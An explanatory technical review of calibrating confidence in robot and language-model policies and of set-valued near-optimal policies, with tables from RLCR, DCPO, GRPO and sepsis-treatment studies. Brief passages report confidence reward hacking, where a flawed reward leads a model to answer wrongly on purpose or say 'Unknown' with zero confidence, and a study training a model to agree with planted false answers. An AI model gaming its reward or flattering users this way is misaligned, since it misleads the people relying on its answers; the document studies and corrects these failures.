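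*VLAConf* constructs a confidence score for robot models without token probabilities. It assigns a random list of +1s and −1s to every step of the successful demonstrations, then trains a small network to predict the list from the robot model's internal features. The network can learn the list exactly for a situation that occurs once, but if a situation occurs 100 times with different lists, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. A large output therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. Platt scaling then uses a small set of successful and failed trials to turn the score into a probability of success.

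Handing control to an expert when this confidence was low raised task success compared with never asking for help. Handing over at random might have helped too, so that comparison alone doesn't show that low confidence was a good signal for when to hand over.

*CalVLA* (2026) uses task outcomes to train the policy's own action probabilities. This goes further than recalibration because it can change the policy's actions as well as its confidence.

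### Choosing actions with recalibrated scores

Recalibration can change a greedy agent's behaviour if the agent stops choosing the single most probable action. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the agent adds up the probabilities of similar actions, such as gripping a handle at neighbouring points, and chooses the action whose neighbourhood has the largest total.

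Suppose that at T = 1 one isolated point has a probability of 55%, and three neighbouring points on the handle have 15% each. The robot grips the isolated point, because the three handle points total only 45%. At T = 2 the isolated point is still the most probable single action, but its probability falls to 39% and the handle points total 61%, so the robot grips the middle one.

Wu and colleagues fitted temperatures to expert demonstrations, using 25 per task for two of the models and 100 per task for the third. The table shows the share of tasks completed for PerAct and RVT, and the average reward out of 1 for CLIPort.

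| Model | Most probable action | Neighbourhood rule, original scores | Neighbourhood rule, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 0.382 | 0.385 | 0.414 |
| RVT | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.623 |
| CLIPort | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

Recalibration appears to help PerAct and RVT, but the standard errors are about 0.012, so the evidence is weak, particularly for RVT. The evidence for the neighbourhood rule itself is stronger. The rule clearly improved CLIPort, which was already fairly well calibrated. When the researchers added small distracting objects to a block-stacking task, the average reward was 0.80 when the policy took the most probable action and 0.97 when it used the neighbourhood rule.

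### Language models tuned on human feedback

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues reported that adjusting a single temperature parameter largely repaired the calibration of a language model tuned on human feedback. The result predates the reasoning models that developers now train with RLVR. According to Mattei and Loureiro's summary of later work, language models are somewhat well calibrated after their initial training, but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both make them less so.

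One temperature is enough only if the model is similarly overconfident on every kind of question. Suppose its confidence is 99% on two equally common kinds of question, but its accuracy is 90% on the first and 50% on the second. A temperature of 5.4 lowers its confidence to 70% on both, which matches the overall accuracy but is 20 points too low for the first kind and 20 points too high for the second. Developers should check calibration for each model and each type of question, even if one temperature worked for an earlier model.

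### Calibrating a model of the world

Some agents plan with a learned model that predicts what each action will lead to. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) recalibrates these predictions instead of the policy's confidence. The agent trains the model on part of its recorded experience and fits the correction to the rest. If demand in a shop falls below the model's predicted 90th percentile on only 75% of days, for example, the correction relabels that level as the 75th percentile. The agent then plans with the corrected model, so its actions can change.

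One paper tested recalibration on ordering perishable goods, using sales records for 100 products from a supermarket chain in Ecuador. The recalibrated agent wasted more units than the original (7,466 against 3,148) but had much smaller shortages (9,327 against 17,358). Waste and shortages combined fell by 18%, although the paper's text gives the improvement as 14%.

Malik and colleagues also prove that calibrated predictions give the correct value for a policy, under these conditions:

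- the states are discrete;
- the policy stays fixed;
- the predictions are calibrated over the states and actions that this policy produces in the long run;
- the value is an average over those same states.

A model's predictions can be correct on average but wrong in every state. Suppose a risky action succeeds 90% of the time in state A and 10% in state B, and the policy visits both equally often. A model that predicts 50% in both is calibrated. If success is worth 1 and a safe action is always worth 0.6, an agent that plans with this model always takes the safe action and earns 0.6. An agent that knew the true chances would take the risky action only in A and earn 0.75 on average.

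*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about world models trained to predict values. Planning requires the correct value for each state, which correct averages don't guarantee. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can still produce good plans if it ranks the actions correctly.

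### Where recalibration fails

A fitted correction stays accurate only if each raw confidence score continues to correspond to the same success rate. Suppose a robot's raw confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a 70% success rate in a well-lit room, and the developer fits the correction there. If the success rate falls to 40% in dim light while the raw confidence stays at 0.95, the robot will still report 70%. The developer would need new trials in dim light to detect the error.

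Recalibration also can't add information that the score lacks. If successful and failed episodes have the same distribution of scores, the best Platt fit has w = 0 and predicts the overall success rate for every episode. A constant forecast can't help anyone decide which episodes to stop. A developer should check AUROC before fitting a correction, and look for a better score if the AUROC is close to 0.50.

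Data gathered under another policy can mislead because policies reach different states. In the example with states A and B, suppose nine out of ten of a new policy's risky actions happen in B. The model's prediction of 50% was calibrated under the old policy, but the action now succeeds only 18% of the time. Expert demonstrations also show only how often the policy agrees with the expert in states the expert reached, and a robot that makes a mistake may end up in states that no demonstration covers. Developers should collect calibration episodes with the policy they will deploy, including its rule for choosing actions, and recalibrate whenever they update the weights.

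## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

If recalibrating a language model's existing score isn't enough, a developer can train the model to state the probability that its answer is correct. The developer then has to change the reward, because rewarding correctness alone doesn't train the model to report uncertainty.

### Why a correctness reward leaves doubt unreported

Suppose a model writes an answer followed by a confidence c, and the answer has a probability p of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe any reward for this task with two functions. The model earns f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong, so its expected reward is

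p · f(c) + (1 − p) · g(c)

RLVR normally sets f to 1 and g to 0, so the expected reward is p for every c. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.6 whether it reports 60% or 100% confidence. This reward also encourages guessing, since an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

Training does affect the other two kinds of confidence. It raises the token probabilities of rewarded answers and increases agreement among samples as the policy concentrates on fewer answers. The three kinds can differ widely on the same question. For example, a model might give the same answer in seven of ten attempts, assign its tokens an average probability of 0.98, and state 95% confidence every time.

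### What GRPO did to one model's confidence

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. They report that its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its positive calibration error (PCE) rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The PCE figures match their token-probability results averaged over five maths tests, although in the text they attribute the figures to a single test, AIME24. The model's stated confidence changed differently from its token probability.

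| Kind of confidence | PCE | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before GRPO | 0.312 | 0.311 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after GRPO | 0.362 | 0.248 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before GRPO | 0.426 | 0.435 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 0.363 | 0.372 | 0.532 |

Both errors in stated confidence fell, largely because accuracy rose by 11 percentage points. But AUROC fell to 0.532, so the trained model's stated confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

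The figures for token probability are inconsistent. PCE adds up only some of the gaps that make up ECE, so by the paper's own definition it can't exceed ECE, yet after training it does. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. With a mean confidence of 0.98 and the reported accuracy of 60.4%, ECE would have to be at least 0.376, but the reported value is 0.248. The reported mean must therefore come from a different measurement. The theory predicts a rise in token probability, but these numbers don't establish how much overconfidence GRPO added. The fall in AUROC for both kinds of confidence is better evidence of harm.

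### Why the answer token shows so little doubt

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct label. The tasks are multiple-choice questions and moderation, in which the model labels a prompt safe or unsafe. Confidence is the probability of the token that names the chosen label. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after training on 500 examples of each task.

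| Training | Accuracy, commonsense questions | ECE | Accuracy, moderation | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |

GRPO left the model far more overconfident than supervised fine-tuning did, but the original model was already overconfident, giving most of its labels a probability close to 1. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. On the commonsense questions, the GRPO model's error rate was 0.162, and its ECE was only slightly lower, at 0.148.

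The results aren't directly comparable, because the fine-tuned models output a label immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that this reasoning causes the problem, because it reaches a conclusion before the model writes the label, and the label token only copies that conclusion.

They tested this by replacing the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task, and again gave it a probability close to 1. The token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the reasoning points to a label, even when the reasoning belongs to another question.

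Suppose a model's reasoning concludes "safe" on 70% of attempts and "unsafe" on 30%, and each time the model assigns 99.9% probability to the label that matches its conclusion. The model's uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning it follows, so a developer can see it only by sampling several attempts.

When Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question from the original models, between 95% and 99.9% of the label tokens had a probability above 0.99. Reinforcement learning would therefore have had few doubtful labels to reinforce, even if the reward had favoured them.

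The remedy is to train the label token separately. Its target is a probability of 1 for the chosen label if that label is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong. GRPO trains all the other tokens as usual. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced ECE from 0.148 to 0.106 on the commonsense questions and from 0.107 to 0.071 on moderation. Accuracy fell by 1.4 and 0.3 points, respectively.

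Even with unlimited training, a model trained on these targets would remain somewhat overconfident. If the label is right with probability p and there are K options, the average target for the chosen label is p + (1 − p)/K. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the model learns to report 80% confidence.

### Rewarding agreement with false claims

Rewarding a model for pleasing the user might damage its calibration more than rewarding it for being right. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to agree with planted wrong answers. The reward was 1 for agreeing, −1 for contradicting and 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording.

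Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE was 0.097 before this training and 0.103 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Accuracy also barely changed, from 55.6% to 54.9%.

This is weak evidence that such training is harmless. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled cases, and 750 training steps may have been too few to overcome its tendency to correct the error. Sahoo measured the probabilities of the four option letters, not the model's stated confidence, so the study doesn't show whether rewarding confident wording made the model's statements less reliable.

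### How GRPO distorts forecasts of chance events

When an outcome depends partly on chance, as the success of an experiment may, the best forecast is a probability. A developer can reward such forecasts with a proper score, which has its highest expected value when the forecast equals the true probability. The log-likelihood and the negative Brier score are both proper. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that GRPO makes models severely overconfident even with a proper score.

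The fault comes from how GRPO calculates the advantage. It samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and the model's forecasts cluster around q with a small standard deviation s. The reward is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't.

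Consider a forecast one standard deviation above the group's mean. If the event happens, its reward beats the mean by about s/q. If the event doesn't happen, its reward falls short by about s/(1 − q). The average advantage before division is therefore

0.7 · s/q − 0.3 · s/(1 − q) = s · (0.7 − q) / (q(1 − q))

This is positive below 0.7, zero at 0.7 and negative above it, so training moves the forecasts towards the true probability.

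But s/q and s/(1 − q) are also the standard deviations of the group's rewards in the two cases. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantage +1 when the event happens and −1 when it doesn't, so its average is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 at every forecast. The table uses a spread of s = 0.01.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average | Average after division |
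|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.020 | −0.020 | +0.008 | +0.4 |
| 0.7 | +0.014 | −0.033 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0.9 | +0.011 | −0.100 | −0.022 | +0.4 |

At a forecast of 0.9, the penalty if the event doesn't happen should be nine times the reward if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference, so training depends only on how often each outcome happens and pushes the forecast towards 1. For an event with a probability of 0.3, the average reward after division is −0.4 and the forecast goes to 0. The Brier score gives the same result because the division also removes the size of its penalties.

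Bereket and Leskovec derive a more general approximation, in which GRPO divides each of the two parts of the advantage by its own standard deviation. The constant +0.4 follows from their formula if the forecasts are close together, every forecast in the group is scored against the same outcome, and the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation is negligible. Their simulations with a true probability of 0.7 are consistent with this analysis. When forecasts were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99, the two standard deviations were equal and the division caused almost no bias. The bias appeared once forecasts concentrated around 0.7 and grew as they moved higher.

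They then compared GRPO with three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation: GRPO with only that step removed, PPO, and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the mean reward of the other samples. The first test used simulated events in 20 categories. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, and they scored it on genes left out of training.

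| Method | ECE, simulated events | ECE, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

In the simulation, GRPO pushed every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99, the most extreme values available. Accuracy was about the same for all four methods in both tests, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the fault. Removing only the division step fixed it, which is strong evidence that the division was the cause. The gene result may exaggerate the harm a careful developer would see, because GRPO's validation score began falling early and the researchers kept a late checkpoint.

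The derivation doesn't apply exactly to a model that states confidence in its own answers, because one group can contain both right and wrong answers. But on easy questions every answer in a group may be right, and the division then magnifies small differences in confidence. Tan and colleagues left the division out of their experiments.

### Paying for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) in 2025. With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

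z − (c − z)²

A right answer stated with confidence c earns a reward of 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². At p = 0.6, the model earns 0.36 on average by reporting 60% and 0.20 by reporting 100%. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

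Without the first z, the model could get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. The expected reward for honest confidence would be −p(1 − p), or −0.24 at p = 0.6, while a wrong answer with a confidence of zero would get 0. Doubling the weight of the squared error also creates this incentive, but only on hard questions, where p is below one half and the expected reward for an honest answer, p(2p − 1), is negative.

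Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They prove that RLCR's reward rules out the incentive, and they test several rewards on Qwen2.5-3B. One dataset is a modified version of HotpotQA, which contains questions about supplied documents. The researchers removed two of the documents, which made some questions much harder. The table shows accuracy on this dataset and on the easiest problems in DeepMath, a maths dataset.

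| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Squared error doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by 15% on the easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. On DeepMath, the model stopped giving correct answers. Models trained with flawed rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. On a third dataset, BigMath, the doubled penalty did almost no harm, so testing a reward on one dataset can't show that it is safe.

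A developer can also choose how heavily to penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. RLCR penalises them equally, but Tan and colleagues constructed other rewards that favour honesty while penalising one more than the other. Models trained with heavier penalties for overconfidence generally ended up less overconfident, which could be useful where a false assurance does more harm than an unnecessary check.

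### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

RLCR trains the reasoning and the stated confidence together with a single reward per response, which can penalise good reasoning. Suppose a model samples four right answers, three with confidence 0.9 and one with 0.1. The first three get a reward of 0.99 each and the last gets 0.19. The mean is 0.79, so the last response has a negative advantage, and training makes its reasoning less likely even though it led to the right answer.

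Ma and colleagues' method, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), avoids this. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Correctness alone determines the advantage for the reasoning tokens. The confidence tokens have a separate reward, minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the correctness of that answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If six of eight answers are right, for example, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

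Averaged over the five maths tests, DCPO's ECE was 0.128, against 0.435 for the starting model's stated confidence. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 60.8%. If the model's confidence had stayed the same, the accuracy gain would have reduced ECE by only about 0.14, so more than half of the improvement came from more realistic confidence. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the rest of the method, ECE was 0.258 and accuracy 57.3%. This is more direct evidence that the separation helps than a comparison with a different method would be.

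However, as Tan and colleagues point out, DCPO's confidence reward is not a proper score. Absolute error is smallest at the median of the targets, not their mean. If the model can't tell which of its eight answers are wrong, its reward is highest when it reports 0.875 every time, even though only 75% of the answers are right. The proof that DCPO leads to calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward the method uses.

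The paper also tries to prove that accuracy and calibration conflict. The argument has four steps:

1. Take a question on which the model is overconfident, so its average confidence is higher than its accuracy.
2. Assume that its right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.
3. Raising accuracy makes the right answers more likely, which also raises average confidence.
4. Better calibration requires lower average confidence, so the two goals pull the model in opposite directions.

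The last step holds only if the accuracy that confidence must match stays fixed, but training raises it. Suppose a model is right half the time and reports 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.85, 0.35 above its accuracy. If accuracy rises to 60%, average confidence rises only to 0.86 and the gap shrinks to 0.26. With a squared error and a target that moves with accuracy, the conflict disappears for every overconfident model, because moving probability from wrong answers to right ones raises accuracy more than it raises average confidence.

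A conflict can still arise in practice, as the example of four right answers shows. But it comes from how the method assigns rewards to tokens, and the proof doesn't establish that the conflict is unavoidable.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues report that RLCR improves calibration but lowers accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model with the same methods in September 2026 and found no such loss of accuracy. The table's first row gives Ma and colleagues' accuracy figures, and the other two rows give the later study's.

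| Tests | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five maths tests | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Eight maths tests | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| Eight general reasoning tests | 43.9% | 44.0% | 44.0% |

The four-point accuracy gap in the first row may be partly due to the prompt. When Ma and colleagues asked the GRPO model to state its confidence, its accuracy fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. That model had not been trained to state confidence, so a fair estimate of the gap is probably between 0.9 and four points. But they found a similar gap for Qwen3-14B, where RLCR averaged about 4.5 points below GRPO.

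Tan and colleagues' results from July 2026 lie between these two positions. RLCR matched the correctness reward on most of their tests but was one to two points worse on DeepMath. Another of their rewards reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%. In theory, this reward is also safe because it gives the model no incentive to be wrong, but such a reward can still make learning harder.

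Training for calibration probably does not have to reduce accuracy. The proof that it must has a gap, and in the later study RLCR reduced ECE from 0.315 to 0.145 on maths without losing accuracy. How much accuracy a given training run loses, if any, depends on the reward, the data and the training details. All of these results come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, so developers of larger models should also train a version with the correctness reward alone and compare the two.

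### Models that rarely state low confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only about the confidence values it tries, even when the reward is good. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. Most answers had one of a few high values, whether they were right or wrong.

A model is slow to learn to report a confidence level it rarely uses, because the plain softmax gradient for an option is proportional to its probability. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on a question and can report either 0.95 or 0.30. The expected squared error is 0.63 for the first and 0.21 for the second. If the model reports each half the time, the gradient on the logit for 0.30 is about 0.106. If it reports 0.30 only once in a thousand times, the gradient is about 0.0004, or 250 times smaller.

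In Wang and colleagues' RLCR run, the model kept using only a few confidence values for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths test than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. They conclude that training mostly corrected average confidence, since AUROC didn't improve during the run. That conclusion is too strong, because in their final tests RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.82 on maths, against 0.72 for the starting model.

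The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's correctness. It then selects equal numbers of examples for each target value, so the model trains on low targets as often as high ones. The model learns to state the target for every answer but learns reasoning only from the correct ones.

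| Training | ECE, maths | ECE, general reasoning | Accuracy, maths | Accuracy, general reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.515 | 64.2% | 43.9% |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 65.3% | 44.0% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 67.2% | 45.7% |

CalibSFT also reduced ECE for the other four confidence-training methods the researchers tried, including DCPO, and average accuracy rose slightly. These results are good evidence that the models' earlier behavior had limited what reinforcement learning could achieve.

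All the training used maths problems, and calibration was much worse on the general reasoning tests. DCPO's ECE was 0.122 on maths, close to the 0.128 that Ma and colleagues reported, but 0.324 on general reasoning. Even with CalibSFT, RLCR's ECE was about twice as high on general reasoning as on maths.

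## Offering a set of near-optimal actions

A system with calibrated confidence may still recommend only one action. In the cup example, the handle had an estimated value of 1.00 and the rim 0.99, and the policy chose the handle almost every time. A person who noticed a crack in the handle would want to know that the rim was nearly as good. A set-valued policy returns a set of near-optimal actions and lets someone else choose among them.

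### The worst picker

A set-valued policy Π maps each state s to a non-empty subset Π(s) of the actions available in s. It doesn't assign probabilities to the actions in Π(s). One of them could then be chosen by a clinician who knows what side effects a patient will tolerate, a machine operator, a second program that compares costs, or a random draw.

Building such sets by keeping every action whose probability is above a cut-off can miss near-optimal actions, because action probabilities don't measure loss. The policy gave the rim a probability of 0.01%, so almost any cut-off would exclude it, although choosing it loses only 0.01 points.

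Milani Fard and Pineau (2008), in *MDPs with Non-Deterministic Policies*, measure loss directly. They define the value of a set-valued policy as the expected return when the picker always makes the most harmful choice:

Q_Π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V_Π(s′)]

V_Π(s) = the smallest Q_Π(s, a) among the actions a in Π(s)

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward and s′ is the next state. To calculate these values, a developer can reverse the sign of every reward, forbid all actions outside the sets, and solve for the best policy. The resulting policy is the worst picker under the original rewards.

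Every other picker does at least as well on average, including one that chooses at random or remembers earlier choices. The developer therefore doesn't need to predict how clinicians will choose. But the guarantee covers only the expected return, so a single episode can still go badly.

A set-valued policy is ε-optimal if V_Π(s) ≥ (1 − ε) · V*(s) in every state, where V* is the optimal value and must not be negative. With ε = 0.05, even someone who always picks the worst action in the set gets at least 95% of the best expected return.

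Adding an action to a set cannot raise the worst-case value, because the picker can still make every choice that was available before. So if a set-valued policy breaks the ε limit, every policy that contains it does too.

### Two acceptable policies with an unacceptable union

Milani Fard and Pineau's small example has three decisions in a row, with a discount factor of almost 1. At each of the first two decisions, action a earns 0 and action b loses 3 points. At the third, a earns 100 and b earns 99. The best return is 100, so with ε = 0.05, someone who always picks the worst action offered must still get at least 95.

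| Decisions at which the set contains both a and b | Worst return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | Yes |
| Third | 99 | Yes |
| First and third | 96 | Yes |
| Second and third | 96 | Yes |
| All three | 93 | No |

The policies with returns of 96 are each acceptable, but a policy that combines their action sets is not. Whether b is safe at the first decision depends on which options the picker will have at the second, so a developer can't build the largest acceptable policy by examining one state at a time.

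The conservative policy avoids this problem by assuming that later choices will already use up the whole allowance. It includes an action only if

r(s, a) + γ · (1 − ε) · E[V*(s′)] ≥ (1 − ε) · V*(s)

At the first decision, b gives −3 + 95 = 92, which is below 95, so the conservative policy excludes it. At the third, b gives 99, so the policy includes it. Each ε has only one conservative policy, which is always ε-optimal, but here it excludes a choice that would have been safe.

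A larger policy is non-augmentable if adding any action would break the limit. Milani Fard and Pineau (2011), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, claim that every non-augmentable policy contains the conservative one. A small change to their example shows this is false. Suppose b lowers the return by 4.5 points at the first decision instead of 3. A policy that offers b only there has a worst return of 95.5. Adding b at the third decision would reduce this to 94.5, and adding it at the second, to 92.5. Both would break the limit, so the policy is non-augmentable, but it lacks the choice that the conservative policy offers at the third decision.

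This matters because their search for the largest policy starts from the conservative one. If the first decision had three such options, each losing 4.5 points, the largest policy would offer all three and no other choices, and the search would miss it. They also give a mixed integer program, a standard form of optimisation problem, which doesn't start from the conservative policy but is slower on large problems.

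### How small losses add up

An action's ordinary value assumes that the agent will act perfectly after this one choice. Whoever picks from the set may instead take a slightly worse action every time, so the losses can add up even if every action offered has a value close to the best.

Suppose the best action earns 0.01 at every step, another earns nothing, and neither changes the state. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.00. Taking the other action once and then following the best policy is worth 0.99, so a rule that allows a 5% loss would include that action in the set. But picking it at every step earns nothing.

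Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, prove the general limit. If every action in every set has an optimal action value within ε of the best, the worst picker loses at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

Keeping the total loss below 0.05 in the example would require an allowance of 0.0005 per action. Short episodes are much safer. If the same decision came up only four times, always picking the worst action offered would lose at most 0.04.

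### Sets of treatments for depression

Milani Fard and Pineau applied their search to data from a clinical trial in which more than 4,000 patients with depression went through up to four steps of treatment. They described each patient by the current step and one of four symptom-score ranges. There were 19 treatments, and the reward was 1 if the patient reached remission and 0 otherwise. The table gives the number of treatments in each set at the second step.

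| Symptom score | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 to 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 to 16 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 to 27 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A doctor could use the whole table, choosing a larger ε to rely more on their own judgement. The search took 1.4 seconds at ε = 0 but 119 seconds at ε = 0.02. Its running time grows exponentially in the worst case, so the method suits problems with at most a few hundred combinations of state and action. The method also needs a complete model of how each treatment changes the patient's state.

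### Learning the sets from experience

Tang and colleagues' algorithm learns the sets without such a model. They write the margin as ζ instead of ε, and include an action if its worst-case value is at least (1 − ζ) · V*(s). The algorithm works as follows:

1. Run ordinary Q-learning to estimate V*, the best achievable value of each state.
2. Start a second table of action values at zero. Take an exploratory action a in state s, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
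3. Form a temporary set of the actions in s′ whose current values in the second table are at least (1 − ζ) · V*(s′).
4. If this set contains any actions, use the lowest value among them as the value of s′. If it is empty, use the highest value of any action, as Q-learning would.
5. Move the value of a in s towards r plus γ times the value of s′, and repeat.

After training, the same threshold determines the final sets of actions. Tang and colleagues call the update near-greedy. It generally leaves more actions to choose from than the conservative rule because it uses the estimated loss from later choices, while the conservative rule assumes the largest loss allowed.

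However, the near-greedy update is less stable than Q-learning. If two tables of action values differ by at most d, their expected Q-learning targets differ by at most γd, which is smaller, so repeated updates converge on a single answer. A near-greedy update can instead make the difference larger. Suppose V*(s′) is 1.00, the margin is 5%, and the two actions in s′ have values of 1.00 and 0.949. Only the first is in the set, so the update uses 1.00. If the second value rises by 0.002 to 0.951, that action enters the set, and the value used in the update falls by 0.049 to 0.951.

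In some problems, no consistent set exists. Tang and colleagues give an example with two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 20%. In the second state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 1, and going left returns the agent to the first state, from which it can come back. If the set for the second state contains only right, going left once before going right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is above the threshold of 0.80, so left should be in the set. But if left is in the set, someone who always picks the worst action in it can go back and forth forever and earn nothing, so left should not be in the set.

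The algorithm provably converges to a unique answer if rewards are non-negative and the agent can never return to an earlier state. It can then settle the values at the end of an episode first and work backwards. In tests on problems with cycles, it usually converged when the margin and discount factor were small, but failed to converge in many cases when either was large. Adding the step number to the state removes cycles but gives the agent many more states to learn.

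A grid puzzle shows why it matters in practice to account for a user who always picks the worst action offered. With margins below 4%, sets based on ordinary action values exceeded the limit while offering only slightly more choice than the near-greedy sets. The conservative rule found no alternatives.

### The sepsis experiment

Tang and colleagues then applied the method to hospital records from 20,940 patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. They grouped measurements into 750 health states and divided treatment into four-hour periods. In each period, the policy chose one of 25 actions, each combining one of five amounts of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. It could generally use an action in a state only if the training records contained at least five examples of that action in that state. The reward was +100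 if the patient survived to discharge and −100 if they died.

With a 5% margin, half of the states had more than one action in their set. Many sets contained neighbouring doses of fluid, which seems medically reasonable. Others included no treatment alongside very high doses of both fluid and vasopressors. The paper suggests that some patients were so ill that these two options led to similar outcomes. But doctors give the highest doses mostly to the sickest patients, so another possible explanation is that the records don't allow a fair comparison.

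The 5% margin is also less strict than it sounds. Ignoring discounting, a state value of 92 means 4% of patients die, and 95% of that value means 6.3% die. For a patient with a 55% chance of survival, the value is only 10, so the same margin allows the chance of death to rise by just 0.25 percentage points. If the reward were 1 for survival and 0 for death, the margin would allow a rise of 2.75 points for this patient. Developers who use a percentage margin therefore have to convert it into deaths, money or another familiar unit.

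Tang and colleagues found larger sets in healthier states and suggest that the choice of treatment matters less for stable patients. The margin may explain part of this. It is 5% of the state's value, so it allows a loss of 4.75 points in a state worth 95 but only 0.5 in a state worth 10. When a state's value is negative, 95% of it is higher than the best achievable value, so no action qualifies and the algorithm falls back on the ordinary greedy update.

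### What off-policy evaluation can establish

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would have performed, using records of decisions made under a different policy. Tang and colleagues used two such methods, which combine predicted values with reweighted patient records. The table shows the results on test patients.

| Policy | Doubly robust estimate | Weighted doubly robust estimate |
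|---|---|---|
| Single best action | 91.6 | 92.2 |
| Sets with a 5% margin | 84.3 | 89.7 |

The clinicians' actual average return was 73.1. The two estimates for the sets differ by 5.4 points, although their standard errors are only 0.6 and 0.3. The standard errors reflect chance variation among the test patients, but not the uncertainty about which method to trust. The sets lose 8% compared with the single best action by the first method and 3% by the second. The paper reports a loss of roughly 5 to 8% and describes it as close to the margin.

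These estimates don't test the margin, because they don't measure what happens when someone always picks the worst action in each set. To make use of more records, the evaluation spread 99% of the probability over the actions in each set and 1% over the others, so it measured mostly random choices from the set. Always picking the worst action could give considerably worse results. A clinician who used extra information about the patient could do better.

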